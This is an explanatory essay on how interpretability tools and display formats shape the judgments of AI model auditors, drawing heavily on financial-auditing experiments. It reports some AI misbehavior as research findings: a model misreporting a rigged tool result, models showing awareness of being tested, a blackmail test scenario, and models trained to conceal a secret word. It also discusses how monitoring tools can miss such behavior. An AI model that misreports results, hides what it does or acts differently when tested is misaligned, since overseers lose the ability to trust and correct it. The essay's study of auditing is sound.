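# How interpretability tools shape the judgments of human model auditors

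## What does a model auditor do, and what do interpretability tools show?

A model auditor examines an AI model and reports a judgment, such as whether the model is safe or whether it behaves as its developer claims. Auditors may work inside or outside the company that built the model. They have mostly worked from what goes into a model and what comes out, but they increasingly also use interpretability tools, which are software that turns a model's internal numbers into something a person can read, such as a label, a score, a graph or a sentence. These tools can point an auditor to a problem that doesn't show in the model's output. They can also make the auditor more confident than the evidence justifies, and it is not obvious in advance which effect is larger. Researchers have run very few experiments on people doing this work, so most of the evidence comes from neighboring groups: financial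 auditors using charts, lay people reading explanations of a model, and AI agents that audit other models.

### What the auditor has to conclude

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides auditing into verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring or characterizing the properties of a model or of the organization that runs it. Under the paper's definition, an audit of a leading AI company does both, using non-public information.

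A benchmark score is at most an input to an auditor's judgment. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, but someone still has to decide what the score is evidence of. Brundage and colleagues note that test questions leak into training data and that some tests do not measure what their names suggest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, did a quite different kind of work from scoring a benchmark when it reviewed a section of a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models (METR 2026). Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was "very low". No score can settle that claim, so the reviewer has to read the argument, ask what would make it false, and decide whether the company's evidence is good enough.

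Participation in audits is voluntary, and the developer usually commissions the audit or at least agrees to it. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs. Interpretability tools need white-box access, which extends to the model's internals. Anthropic has since begun to give a METR team employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations that will work inside the company, but safety researchers told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the program falls far short of what OpenAI had promised.

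The assignments vary a good deal. One of the four, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Another, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists their questions: whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, whether tests can bring out such behavior, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

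### One question, from transcript to finding

An auditor may need to find out whether a model is hiding something it is doing. Anthropic's staff faced this question while auditing their model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the case in enough detail to follow.

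A user gives the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asks it to use a code-execution tool, which the testers have rigged to return 492. The model replies that the answer is 491 and never mentions the conflicting result. Its standing instructions state that tool outputs are hidden from the user for security reasons, but also require it to report results accurately.

From the transcript alone, an auditor can report that the model misreported a tool result but has little evidence about why. The model may have relied on its own arithmetic (491 is correct), or it may have been covering something up.

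The auditors then ran a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a short description of the model's internal state at a chosen point in the text. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and went back to that number instead of using the tool's result. They also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the point where the model wrote the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

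As a cross-check, they built an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each internal component pushed the model toward a particular output. In the graph, a component for "ends in 91" that had been active since the original problem outweighed a component for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's output.

One part of the finding is better supported than the other. Two different methods trace the number to the same source. The interpretation of the deception references depends on one tool's wording and where in the text that wording appeared, and the graph provides little evidence for or against it, so a more suspicious auditor who saw the same output could have opened the report with the word "deception".

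### What each tool puts on the screen

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes in these layers are called activations. Nobody can tell what they mean just by looking at them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to study the network. A researcher can start from a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, or break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guesses.

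A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept, such as deception, from a model's activations. Its maker collects texts that do and do not involve the concept and fits the classifier to the activations they produce. The auditor sees a score for each token or text. By then, the maker has already chosen the concept, the example texts, the layer, and the score that triggers an alarm. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes detect correlations, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the model uses the concept to produce its answer.

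A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and approximates each of a model's activations as the sum of a few of them. The auditor sees a list of the features active on a passage, each with a strength and a short label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that a person or another AI model writes the labels after training, by looking at the inputs on which each feature is most active and noting what they have in common. A label such as "chocolate in recipes" is therefore that person's or model's summary of examples. A concept that rarely occurs in the training texts, which the autoencoder's maker chooses, may get no feature at all.

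An attribution graph is a diagram that links these kinds of features for a single output, with arrows showing estimated influence. To the auditor, it looks like a flow chart from the words of the problem to the answer. Its labels are feature labels, which someone likewise chose after inspecting examples.

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model trained to answer questions about activations inserted into its prompt. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such oracles on about a million examples. In their leading illustration, a second model has learned to give hints about a secret word, "tree", without ever saying it. The auditor feeds that model's activations to the oracle, types a question about the word, and reads the answer.

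The wording of a question can affect how well an oracle answers it. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions by hand for each setting of their secret-keeping tests and used the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained their own oracles, found that simple rewordings shifted scores by 10% in either direction. Getting one answer can also take a good deal of preparation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to test whether a model believed it was being evaluated or in real use. The researchers gave the oracle activations from three depths of the network, presented the two options in both orders in case it leaned toward the more recent one, and compared how strongly it favored each word numerically. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the concern that an oracle may reconstruct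 the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case the auditor learns nothing that was not already in the transcript.

A natural-language autoencoder needs no question. It consists of two models. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor, $\mathrm{AR}$, turns the text back into an activation. Training adjusts both to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right],$$

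the average squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction. The auditor sees four or five short passages of English about a single token.

The formula does not reward sentences for being true or readable. They are readable mainly because the researchers had earlier trained the verbalizer to imitate summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and builds unknown biases into the tool. Extended training can also hurt performance on some auditing tasks, as Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*.

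More choices follow once the tool exists, and a single figure can hide them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, against less than 1% of real conversations. To produce figures of this kind, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues:

- picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript;
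- generated a description for each token;
- had an AI grader look for references to being tested;
- counted the whole transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions qualified.

They checked the grader against 186 descriptions that two of them had graded by hand, and it agreed 97% of the time. They call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary, though, and advise using the results to compare conditions, not as absolute rates. In one test, which gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the procedure found less awareness than the model had openly stated, apparently because the random tokens mostly missed the relevant passage. The choice of tokens matters in other models too. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in models trained to conceal a particular word, the descriptions named that word at only 14% to 27% of positions.

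To test whether an interpretability tool helps, researchers need an audit whose answer they already know. So they deliberately train a test model to have a known hidden behavior, called a planted behavior, as with the secret word. The transcript-only baseline is how well an auditor does on such a model using only its inputs and outputs. Uplift is how much better the auditor does with the tool than at baseline. In many of these tests the auditor is an AI agent, including the "auditor equipped with NLAs" that Anthropic reports uncovered a model's hidden motivation.

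### Skepticism and how it fails

Professional skepticism is the financial auditor's duty to keep a questioning mind and assess evidence critically. A model auditor exercises it by asking which tokens a tool covered when the tool shows "no sign of deception". Although the term appears in auditing standards, Nolder and Kadous, in *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory*, found no clear consensus on what skepticism is or how to measure it.

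Researchers commonly measure skeptical judgments and skeptical actions. A skeptical judgment is noticing that something is or may be wrong, which shows up as a higher estimate of risk. A skeptical action is doing something about it, usually demanding more evidence. In the arithmetic case, marking the missing 492 as possible concealment would be a judgment, and building the attribution graph was an action. More of either is not automatically better. Nolder and Kadous warn that pushing auditors to demand more evidence can raise the cost of an audit without raising its quality, and they describe skepticism as involving critical analysis of evidence as well as doubt. An interpretability tool that made auditors uneasy about every model would likewise raise both measures without helping anyone.

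Psychologists and auditing researchers also have names for the ways in which judgment goes wrong:

- Anchoring is staying too close to the first number or conclusion one saw. An auditor reads that a model shows test awareness on 26% of problems, learns that the sampling was poor, and revises the figure to 24% instead of starting again.
- Over-reliance is following a tool's output when it is wrong. One natural-language autoencoder attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that contained no such words. An auditor who cites the jacket without checking the transcript has over-relied on the tool.
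- Automation bias is the tendency to favor automated output over contradicting information, or to miss what the tool did not flag. A tool highlights three passages in a long transcript, the auditor reads those three, and the damaging passage is somewhere else.
- False assurance is more confidence that a model is safe than the audit evidence supports. Fifty tokens come back clean, and the auditor writes that the model has no hidden aims.

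An auditor can use a tool exactly as its maker intended and still end up overconfident if the problem leaves no trace in the part of the model that the tool covers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists "false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding" among the field's risks.

### Why financial auditing is a useful comparison, and where it breaks down

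Brundage and colleagues call financial auditing perhaps the richest source of analogies for auditing AI, including cautionary ones. In both fields, an expert judges evidence that comes largely from the party being audited. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents inside AI companies, depended on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for access to their most capable internal models. Auditors who use interpretability may also depend on the developer for the tool itself. Anthropic, for example, made its natural-language autoencoder from copies of its own model, and its own staff used it to audit that model. An outside auditor using the same tool would be in roughly the position of an accountant whose client had written the analytics software.

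Accountants have also long used displays that direct their attention. Audit data analytics, for example, are tests that use data analysis or charts to find patterns and anomalies in a client's records. Researchers have run experiments on how auditors respond to them. The stated target of a financial audit is reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence that the accounts are free of serious misstatement.

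Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators working inside AI companies should have access to or how they should report. For now, the companies are writing some of the terms themselves. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles that it wants its outside assessors to work to. These include time for OpenAI to fix problems before the assessors publish.

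Model auditors have more trouble than accountants in checking their findings against the truth. An accountant who doubts a cash balance can write to the bank, but no third party holds a record of what a model's activations meant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they cannot check their test-awareness measurements against the truth. Instead, they changed the conditions, for instance by rewriting test prompts to look more like real requests, and looked at whether the measurements moved as expected. The measurements did, though several of the differences were within the noise. This difference from accounting is one of degree, since accountants also have to judge estimates, such as the value of a doubtful loan, before any fact exists to confirm them. Experiments on how accountants handle estimates probably apply better to model auditing than experiments on how they check invoices.

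Model auditing differs most from financial auditing in how the subject behaves under examination. Managers can falsify a ledger, but its entries don't change depending on who reads them. A model produces much of its evidence in response to the auditor's own prompts, and it may respond differently when those prompts look like a test. If it does, even careful testing can produce a clean transcript and lead the auditor to the wrong conclusion. That possibility is a large part of why auditors want to look inside models.

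## Do charts make financial auditors more skeptical?

Charts can make financial auditors more skeptical, but the effect depends on the chart and on how skepticism is measured. In one experiment, auditors who saw employees' messages as a word cloud budgeted about 8% more hours of testing than those who saw them as a bar graph. Yet the two groups would have cut the client's disputed revenue by about the same amount on average. Other experiments suggest that pictures can make auditors less skeptical. Junior auditors who received their evidence as pictures were more confident than those who received it as text, and accounting students who received pictures rated the risk lower.

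People who build interpretability tools also have to choose a format. But nobody in these experiments examined an AI model, so applying the results to model auditors is an inference.

### A word cloud against a bar graph

The most detailed comparison of two formats is in *Psychophysiological Responses to Data Visualization and Visualization Effects on Auditors' Judgments* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2018). The study displayed 8,117 messages from employees about their employer, 55% of them negative and 18% positive, as a word cloud and as a bar graph. The word cloud showed words from the messages, with size, color and weight reflecting how the words were used. The bar graph showed how many messages were positive, neutral or negative each day.

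The researchers expected the word cloud to produce more arousal, or mental or emotional alertness, than the bar graph. They tracked the eyes of 74 students at an Australian university while each student looked at both displays, because pupils widen with both effort and emotion. Relative to each student's own average across the two displays, pupil size averaged 1.023 on the word cloud and 0.979 on the bar graph.

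That gap of about 4% was consistent across students, but a difference in brightness between the two images could also explain it, because pupils react to light. The researchers kept the booth dim, but they describe no step to match the images' brightness. They also found no significant difference in how long students looked at each display, and took this as a good sign for efficiency. This is weak evidence, because each display stayed on the screen for a fixed 90 seconds.

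In the second experiment, 120 auditors from two of the Big 4 accounting firms, with an average of 2.7 years of audit experience, worked through a case. The researchers excluded another 23 auditors who gave impossible answers, such as amounts above total revenue. The client in the case ran human resources for a customer and would earn a bonus of up to $4 million if few of the customer's employees quit. It recorded the full bonus before the audited figures on departures were available. The client's own survey suggested that morale was good, but the word cloud or bar graph contradicted it.

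The researchers also varied where the messages came from. Half of the auditors read that they were emails to the customer's management, which an auditor could verify. The other half read that they were social media posts that employees were believed to have written. Each auditor then recommended how much of the bonus the client should record and budgeted hours for testing revenue, knowing that the same work had taken 100 hours the year before. These are the averages that Rose and colleagues report, with the implied cut added:

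| Display and source | Bonus the auditors would allow | Implied cut from $4 million | Hours budgeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word cloud, emails | $1.97 million | $2.03 million | 142 |
| Word cloud, social media | $2.96 million | $1.04 million | 138 |
| Bar graph, emails | $2.61 million | $1.39 million | 131 |
| Bar graph, social media | $2.61 million | $1.39 million | 128 |

The word cloud had a modest effect on hours. Auditors who saw it budgeted 139.9 hours on average, compared with 129.3 for those who saw the bar graph, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.034, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the format made no difference). Every group budgeted well above 100 hours, but all of them saw a contradicting chart, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the increase over 100 came from seeing a chart at all.

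The format had no detectable overall effect on how much revenue auditors would have let the client keep. The average was $2.51 million with the word cloud and $2.61 million with the bar graph (p = 0.53), where a lower amount indicates more skepticism. With the word cloud, auditors allowed about $1 million less when the data came from emails than when it came from social media, but the source made no difference with the bar graph. The direction of the word-cloud difference is easy to misread because the paper's text reverses the two averages, although its table and graph agree with each other.

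The word cloud seems to have made auditors pay attention to where the data came from. Auditors who saw it cut more than the bar-graph group when the source was good, and less when it was poor. The evidence for this interaction is borderline, with p = 0.057 on the usual two-sided test and 0.029 on the one-sided test that the researchers preferred.

Auditors planned more hours of work after seeing the word cloud, however, whether the messages came from emails or social media. That could be sensible, because an alarming chart from a doubtful source is a good reason to look for better evidence. It could also mean that a striking chart leads auditors to plan more work whether or not its source is reliable.

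It is also unclear whether arousal was the cause. The word cloud showed auditors some of the employees' words, while the bar graph showed only counts. Auditors who saw the word cloud judged the employees to be much unhappier (−208 versus −133 on a scale from −400 to +100), but they may have reacted to the additional detail rather than the format. The researchers did not measure the auditors' pupils to check for arousal. The distinction matters to tool designers because it affects whether they should try to make a display more vivid or more informative.

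The working paper's abstract says that auditors who saw the more arousing display recommended greater reductions to reported revenue, but the paper's table does not support this. The closest support is a separate rating of how likely it was that total revenue was overstated, which was higher with the word cloud (p = 0.050). In the published version, *Effects of data visualization choices on psychophysiological responses, judgment, and audit quality*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2022) added an analysis of facial expressions and made a weaker claim, that arousing displays "can enhance" auditors' ability to recognize and use contradicting evidence. One university's record of the article still has the stronger wording.

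An experiment with lay people provides some support for the interaction. In *Effects of data visualizations on jurors' judgments*, participants acted as jurors in negligence cases against auditors. Displays that provoked a stronger emotional response led them to judge the auditor more negligent, but only when they considered the source of the data reliable. Finding a similar pattern in a different group makes it less likely that the borderline result among auditors was due to chance.

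### Pictures against text

A vivid display can also draw attention to the weaker of two pieces of evidence. Mugwira (2023) tested this in *Implications to the Audit Process of Auditing that uses Data Analytics Tools* with 91 junior auditors in Norway, who had 22 months of experience on average. The test was for availability bias, the tendency to rely on whatever information comes to mind most easily.

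The auditors assessed the revenue of a fictional sportswear distributor. They had one piece of evidence about goods customers had returned and another about invoices still uncleared at year-end, and had to say which indicated the higher risk of a serious misstatement. Experienced auditors had picked the returns in a pilot test. Mugwira varied which piece appeared as a picture and which as text.

When the returns and the invoices had the same format, 86% to 88% of the auditors chose the returns. When the returns were a picture and the invoices were text, 82% chose the returns, but only 41% did when the formats were swapped. The information was the same each time, so changing which item was shown as a picture reversed the majority. Each group had only 22 to 25 people, but the difference between 82% and 41% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005).

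More worryingly, pictures raised auditors' confidence without making them more accurate. On an 11-point scale, auditors who saw only pictures rated their confidence at 6.27, and those who saw only text rated theirs at 5.28, but the two groups picked the better piece of evidence about equally often. In a further analysis, Mugwira found signs that confident auditors in the picture group planned less follow-up testing. These results are about as close as the accounting experiments come to showing false assurance.

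A model auditor could easily face the same situation if a tool draws a colorful graph for one suspicious behavior while the only evidence of another is a paragraph in a transcript. Mugwira's result gives some reason to expect auditors, especially junior ones, to give the graph more weight than it deserves.

Students showed a similar tendency. Sihombing, Narsa and Harymawan (2023), in *Big data analytics and auditor judgment*, gave 109 accounting students the results of an analysis as either visuals or text. Those who saw the visuals rated the audit risk lower and relied on the analysis more. The lower ratings may have been accurate, but together with the greater reliance, they are what one would expect if people found visual output more trustworthy.

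Format does not always have a detectable effect. In another experiment in the same dissertation, Mugwira and three co-authors tested 82 auditors in Norway and Germany. The auditors first used ordinary financial statements to rate the risk in a company's revenue on a scale from 1 to 10. They then received evidence from process mining, which reconstructs the path every transaction took through the client's systems. Half saw a chart of those paths and half read a description of it, and then all of them rated the risk again.

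The average rating rose from 5.0 to 6.3, by about 1.6 points with the chart and 1.0 with the text. That difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a real difference of half a point. Auditors who saw the chart did better on later questions about the case (86% against 74%), so they had apparently understood or remembered more, though they were not measurably more skeptical than those who saw the text.

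Auditors who said that the new evidence contradicted the earlier evidence raised their ratings by 2.3 points on average, while those who said that it confirmed the earlier evidence barely changed theirs. Both groups had received the same facts, so even a display that presents a discrepancy clearly may not affect an auditor who does not recognize it as one.

### When the chart arrives, and what it shows first

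Greater alertness does not help auditors who look at the right chart but miss the pattern. In a 2017 paper, four of the researchers behind the word-cloud study asked when firms should introduce analyses of this kind during an audit. Rose and colleagues later cited that paper for the finding that auditors can fail to detect even simple patterns in visualizations of large data sets.

Auditors can give the same evidence different weight depending on the stage of the audit. In the process-mining experiment, Mugwira and colleagues told half of the auditors that they were planning the audit and the other half that they were doing detailed testing. The evidence raised risk ratings by 0.85 points in the planning group and by 1.76 points in the testing group (p = 0.04). The researchers think auditors find evidence less persuasive during planning because they treat it as preliminary.

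Model auditors often use interpretability tools early, to get ideas about what to investigate. If they react as these accountants did, they could give a warning found during exploration about half the weight they would give the same warning in a formal test. Some discount is reasonable when the early work is rougher, but in this experiment the evidence was identical and only the label differed.

Most software also opens on a default display. Baaske (2021), in *The Use of Data Analytic Visualizations to Inform the Audit Risk Assessment*, studied what happens when that default suits the data poorly. Auditors tended to anchor on the first chart they saw, even though they could reconfigure it. As a result, they missed anomalies that another view would have shown, and then assessed the risk as lower.

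Baaske also asked auditors to document high-risk items as they worked. With this prompt, they searched for and recorded more such items and spent more time interacting with the charts, which reduced the anchoring. Auditors might also anchor less if they wrote down what they expect before opening a chart.

Defaults probably matter at least as much in interpretability tools, because each display depends on so many settings. Unlike a badly scaled bar chart, a poor sample of tokens, such as the one in the blackmail test on Anthropic's model, may show no sign that another setting would produce a different display.

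A display can also leave out how uncertain its contents are. *Effects of uncertainty visualization on attention* reports two experiments on showing the uncertainty in an AI system's recommendations. In the first, participants paid more attention to the uncertainty when it was built into the chart than they did under current practice. This doesn't show that they used the uncertainty correctly, but it suggests that the range should appear in the chart rather than in a footnote. A display of "test awareness: 26%" could also show how much the figure changes when the tool samples different tokens.

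Who made the chart may also matter. *Blind spot for auditors* (Shipman, 2025) describes an experiment on this question by Li, Brazel and colleagues, which looked at inherited data tests.

### Doubt from a messy file

If output that is easy to read makes people too comfortable, output that is hard to read might make them too suspicious. Andiola, Brink and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Client data files and auditor skepticism* using "dirty" files, the auditors' term for client spreadsheets that contain errors or irrelevant material. Such files are common, and the professionals in the study said they spent 32% of their time cleaning them up.

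The 97 accounting professionals, who had 9.5 years of public accounting experience on average, reviewed a list of money that customers owed to a bottle manufacturer. They started from an estimated 20% chance that the account was misstated and from the previous year's sample of ten items. Some received a clean list. Others received one with five small errors, including typing mistakes, blank cells and a total that did not match the balance sheet. The researchers also gave some participants a longer version of the list, with additional columns for things like phone numbers and contact names. Andiola and colleagues then measured how far each person raised the estimate, which is a skeptical judgment, and the planned sample, which is a skeptical action:

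| Client file | Average rise in estimated chance of misstatement | Average items added to the sample | Median items added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, short | 16.5 points | 1.8 | 0 |
| Clean, extra columns | 23.0 points | 3.2 | 0 |
| Errors, short | 26.9 points | 3.2 | 0 |
| Errors, extra columns | 35.1 points | 5.8 | 5 |

Errors raised both measures, as they should. The extra columns also raised the sample size (p = 0.029), although columns such as the customer's phone number have no bearing on whether the customer owes the money. Responses varied, and in three of the four groups the median participant added nothing to the sample. The median participant added to it only when the file had both errors and extra columns, even though people who saw errors in a short file had also become more worried about the account.

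An eye-tracking experiment with 37 auditing students suggests why. With the extra columns on the screen, the students' eyes stopped an average of 240 times when the file contained errors and 67 times when it was clean. With the short file, the averages were 145 and 110. The researchers took more frequent stops as a sign of difficulty. Students whose eyes stopped more often tended to raise their estimates of misstatement more, and those with higher estimates planned larger samples. The researchers' explanation is that people treat difficulty in reading something as a sign that it is unreliable.

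Andiola and colleagues conclude that combining errors with clutter makes auditors excessively skeptical, which wastes hours they could have spent on riskier areas. This is plausible, but the experiment does not fully establish it. They predicted that clutter would magnify the effect of errors, but the standard test for that was not significant among the professionals (p = 0.48 for sample size). A test tailored to their predicted pattern was significant, but that pattern would also fit reasonably well if the effects of errors and clutter simply added together. More importantly, a total that doesn't match the balance sheet is a fair reason to test more items, and the case had no right answer against which to judge how many were too many.

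Interpretability tools produce a lot of clutter. A sparse autoencoder may list dozens of active features for one passage, many with vague labels, and an auditor who struggles through the list could become suspicious of an ordinary model. A natural-language autoencoder, by contrast, writes fluent English even when its description is wrong. If ease of reading affects model auditors as it seems to affect accountants, they will trust the fluent tool too much and the cluttered one too little, regardless of which is more accurate.

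Auditors can also score higher on a measure of skepticism while doing less thorough work. Hummel and colleagues had 284 practicing auditors assess a case either intuitively or deliberately, with the information presented verbally or visually. With the verbal version, the intuitive group gave higher estimates of the risk of misstatement, which on their own would suggest more skepticism. With the visual version, the two groups' estimates did not differ. In both formats, the intuitive group finished faster but identified fewer risks and controls.

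A format can change what auditors notice, how much work they plan and how heavily they weigh the source of the data, but each of these changes helps only if it applies to the right evidence. Most of the accounting experiments can't test this, because their clients are fictional and there is no correct answer to compare the auditors' judgments with. Test models with planted behaviors provide that answer. A researcher could give auditors a mixture of models with and without a planted behavior, vary only the display, and see whether the auditors' added doubt is directed at the models that have one.

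## Why do auditors see a warning and leave it alone?

Following up a warning takes time and uses up goodwill, and most warnings have an innocent explanation. Accountants seem to follow up less when someone else built the test that raised the warning, and when such tests often raise false alarms. They also expect a worse evaluation if they investigate and find nothing. All of this evidence comes from accountants and accounting students, so applying it to model auditors is an inference.

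### Identical charts, different builders

The most detailed experiment is by Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023), in *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*. They gave an online case to 173 senior auditors in the Netherlands with an average of 4.5 years of experience. Each auditor estimated what a sporting goods business should have sold, compared the estimate with the recorded sales, and decided whether to test further.

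Recorded sales had grown, and the budget, the industry trend and the other financial figures fitted that growth. But non-financial measures, such as the numbers of customers and employees, had fallen sharply. One of five line charts plainly showed this mismatch, which earlier research had found at companies that committed fraud.

The researchers randomly assigned the auditors to groups that differed in where the charts came from:

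- The "developed" group wrote down what data they would use, read that they had spent 20 hours on the work, and built one of the five charts in a spreadsheet. That chart did not contain the warning. They then received finished versions of all five.
- The "inherited" group read that a colleague named Sam had built the charts.
- The "inherited with memo" group also read a memo from Sam that listed the data, the five charts and the 20 hours of work.
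- The "no charts" group had only the underlying figures.

All the auditors read that the work on sales was about to go over budget and that the client's filing deadline was close, which gave them a reason not to follow up. Li and colleagues recorded whether each auditor wanted additional testing. They also built a composite measure that counted auditors who would test the non-financial figures, ask the client about them, or tell their own manager about them. They then asked the auditors whether they had noticed anything inconsistent, and how likely it was, from 0 to 10, that sales were misstated.

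| Group | Auditors | Wanted additional testing | Acted on the warning (composite) | Reported noticing it | Average risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 34 | 26% | 21% | 29% | 4.15 |
| Developed | 35 | 54% | 37% | 31% | 5.17 |
| Inherited with memo | 70 | 34% | 47% | 46% | 4.99 |
| No charts | 34 | not given | 53% | 41% | 4.88 |

Auditors who helped develop the charts were about twice as likely to want additional testing as those who inherited them, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (two-sided p = 0.02). The difference on the composite measure, 37% against 21%, is much less certain. Li and colleagues call it marginal at a one-sided p of 0.07, which is 0.13 two-sided. Only the composite required auditors to mention the non-financial figures. So the experiment is decent evidence that developing the charts made auditors more willing to do extra work, but weaker evidence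 that it made them pursue this particular warning.

The memo, by contrast, did not significantly raise the share who wanted additional testing, but it more than doubled the share who acted on the warning (p = 0.01). Much of that increase came from auditors telling their manager, which 44% did with the memo and 21% without it. Telling a manager takes little effort, and it may be enough if the manager then acts.

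NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025), a press release on the published paper, gives the same figures for additional testing (26%, 54% and 34%). It describes the memo group's 34% as substantially better than 26%, although the difference was not significant in the 2023 draft. It also describes the 54% as auditors who wanted more work and went to their boss or the client's management, but in the draft that figure is only the share who wanted more testing. The composite figures in the table come from the draft.

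The group without charts provides a useful comparison, because everyone in the word-cloud experiment saw a chart of some kind. Here, auditors without charts acted on the warning more often than those who inherited them (53% against 21%, p < 0.01), although the two groups did not differ significantly on additional testing. The charts saved time. Auditors without them spent 759 seconds on the data, compared with 535 for those who helped develop their charts, and opened the raw figures 4.4 times instead of 2.5. Li and colleagues consider these two groups similar in how much they acted, and conclude that charts can make an audit more efficient without reducing skepticism if auditors help to develop them. That may be right, but with about 35 people in each group, the study could easily miss a real difference between the 37% who acted in the group that helped develop charts and the 53% who acted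 without charts.

Most of these auditors never reported noticing the warning. The differences in noticing between groups were not statistically significant, so Li and colleagues attribute the problem to action rather than judgment. But the measure of noticing was rough. It came from an open question at the end, and in the developed group 13 people acted on the warning while only 11 later reported noticing it. Inheriting the charts may also have affected judgment slightly, since the inherited group rated the risk about a point lower than the developed group (p = 0.09).

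### Does it matter whose test it is?

Li and colleagues attribute their results to psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine". People come to feel this way about things they control, know intimately or have put effort into. An auditor who feels a test is theirs should also feel responsible for dealing with its findings.

The group that developed the charts reported somewhat more ownership of them than the group that inherited them (4.74 versus 3.63 on a scale from 0 to 10, p = 0.06). A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, supported a path from developing the charts, through ownership, to additional testing. This is suggestive, but the researchers randomly assigned who developed the charts, not who felt ownership, so conscientious auditors might simply both feel more ownership and do more testing.

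Ownership explains the memo's effect less well. In the draft, the memo's estimated effect on ownership was slightly negative overall. The memo raised action from 11% to 55% among the half of auditors who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire, and had almost no effect on the rest (33% against 38%). The researchers suggest that empathetic readers came to share Sam's investment in the charts. The abstract of the published version, *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2026), attributes both effects to ownership without this qualification.

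Attention could also explain part of the results. Sam's memo listed each chart by title, including the one with the warning, which compared sales growth with the non-financial measures. The developed group read the same list, but the group that simply inherited the charts did not, so it had one less pointer to that chart. Li and colleagues checked whether the memo worked by making the charts seem more reliable, and found no difference in confidence between the groups. That doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that people look harder at something they have just read about.

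The negative effect of inheriting a chart appeared only among auditors with above-average experience of data visualizations. Li and colleagues infer that the problem could grow as charts become more common, but they did not test why experience matters. Perhaps beginners have to study an unfamiliar chart carefully whoever made it, while experienced users skim a colleague's chart and read only their own carefully. Splitting the participants by experience leaves fewer than 20 people in a typical group, so I wouldn't rely much on this result until someone replicates it.

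Every version of the case also contained a warning, so more follow-up always looked better. Auditors who feel ownership of a test might pursue its false alarms just as eagerly, and this experiment could not have detected that.

### Alarms that are usually false

False alarms give auditors another reason to ignore a warning. In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) varied how often an analytic tool raised false red flags. Practicing auditors showed little skepticism toward the red flags when the false-alarm rate was higher. Consistently rewarding auditors for skepticism made them significantly more skeptical, but not when the false-alarm rate was higher and further investigation was less likely to find a misstatement.

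Some of this is sensible, because a warning from a tool that is usually wrong is weaker evidence, and an auditor with a fixed budget should spend less time on it. Li's *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors' data analytics journey* also lists late reports, overrun budgets and strained client relations as consequences of chasing every anomaly. Ignoring alarms is a mistake when auditors discount them more than the error rate justifies, or when the habit carries over to a warning that is much stronger than usual. We can't tell from Barr-Pulliam and colleagues' results how much of the drop was a mistake in this sense.

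One recommendation is to calibrate tools to reduce false alarms, and the result on rewards supports this, since encouragement apparently can't compensate for a tool that is wrong too often. But the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to make the tool less sensitive, which causes it to miss more real problems. Li warns that these misses threaten audit quality more directly than false alarms do. They are also harder for auditors to notice and complain about, because a missed problem looks the same as a clean result, and a tool that processes a very large data set may give the impression that nothing is missing.

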